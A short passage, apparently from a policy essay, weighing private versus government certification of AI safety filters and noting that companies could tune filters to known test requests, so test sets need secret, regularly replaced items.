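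If developers choose and pay private certifiers, the certifiers may compete by being lenient. Government testing avoids that problem but tends to be slower, and small providers may struggle to afford either. Either way, a company could train its filters on known test requests, so testers would need to keep some requests secret and replace them often.
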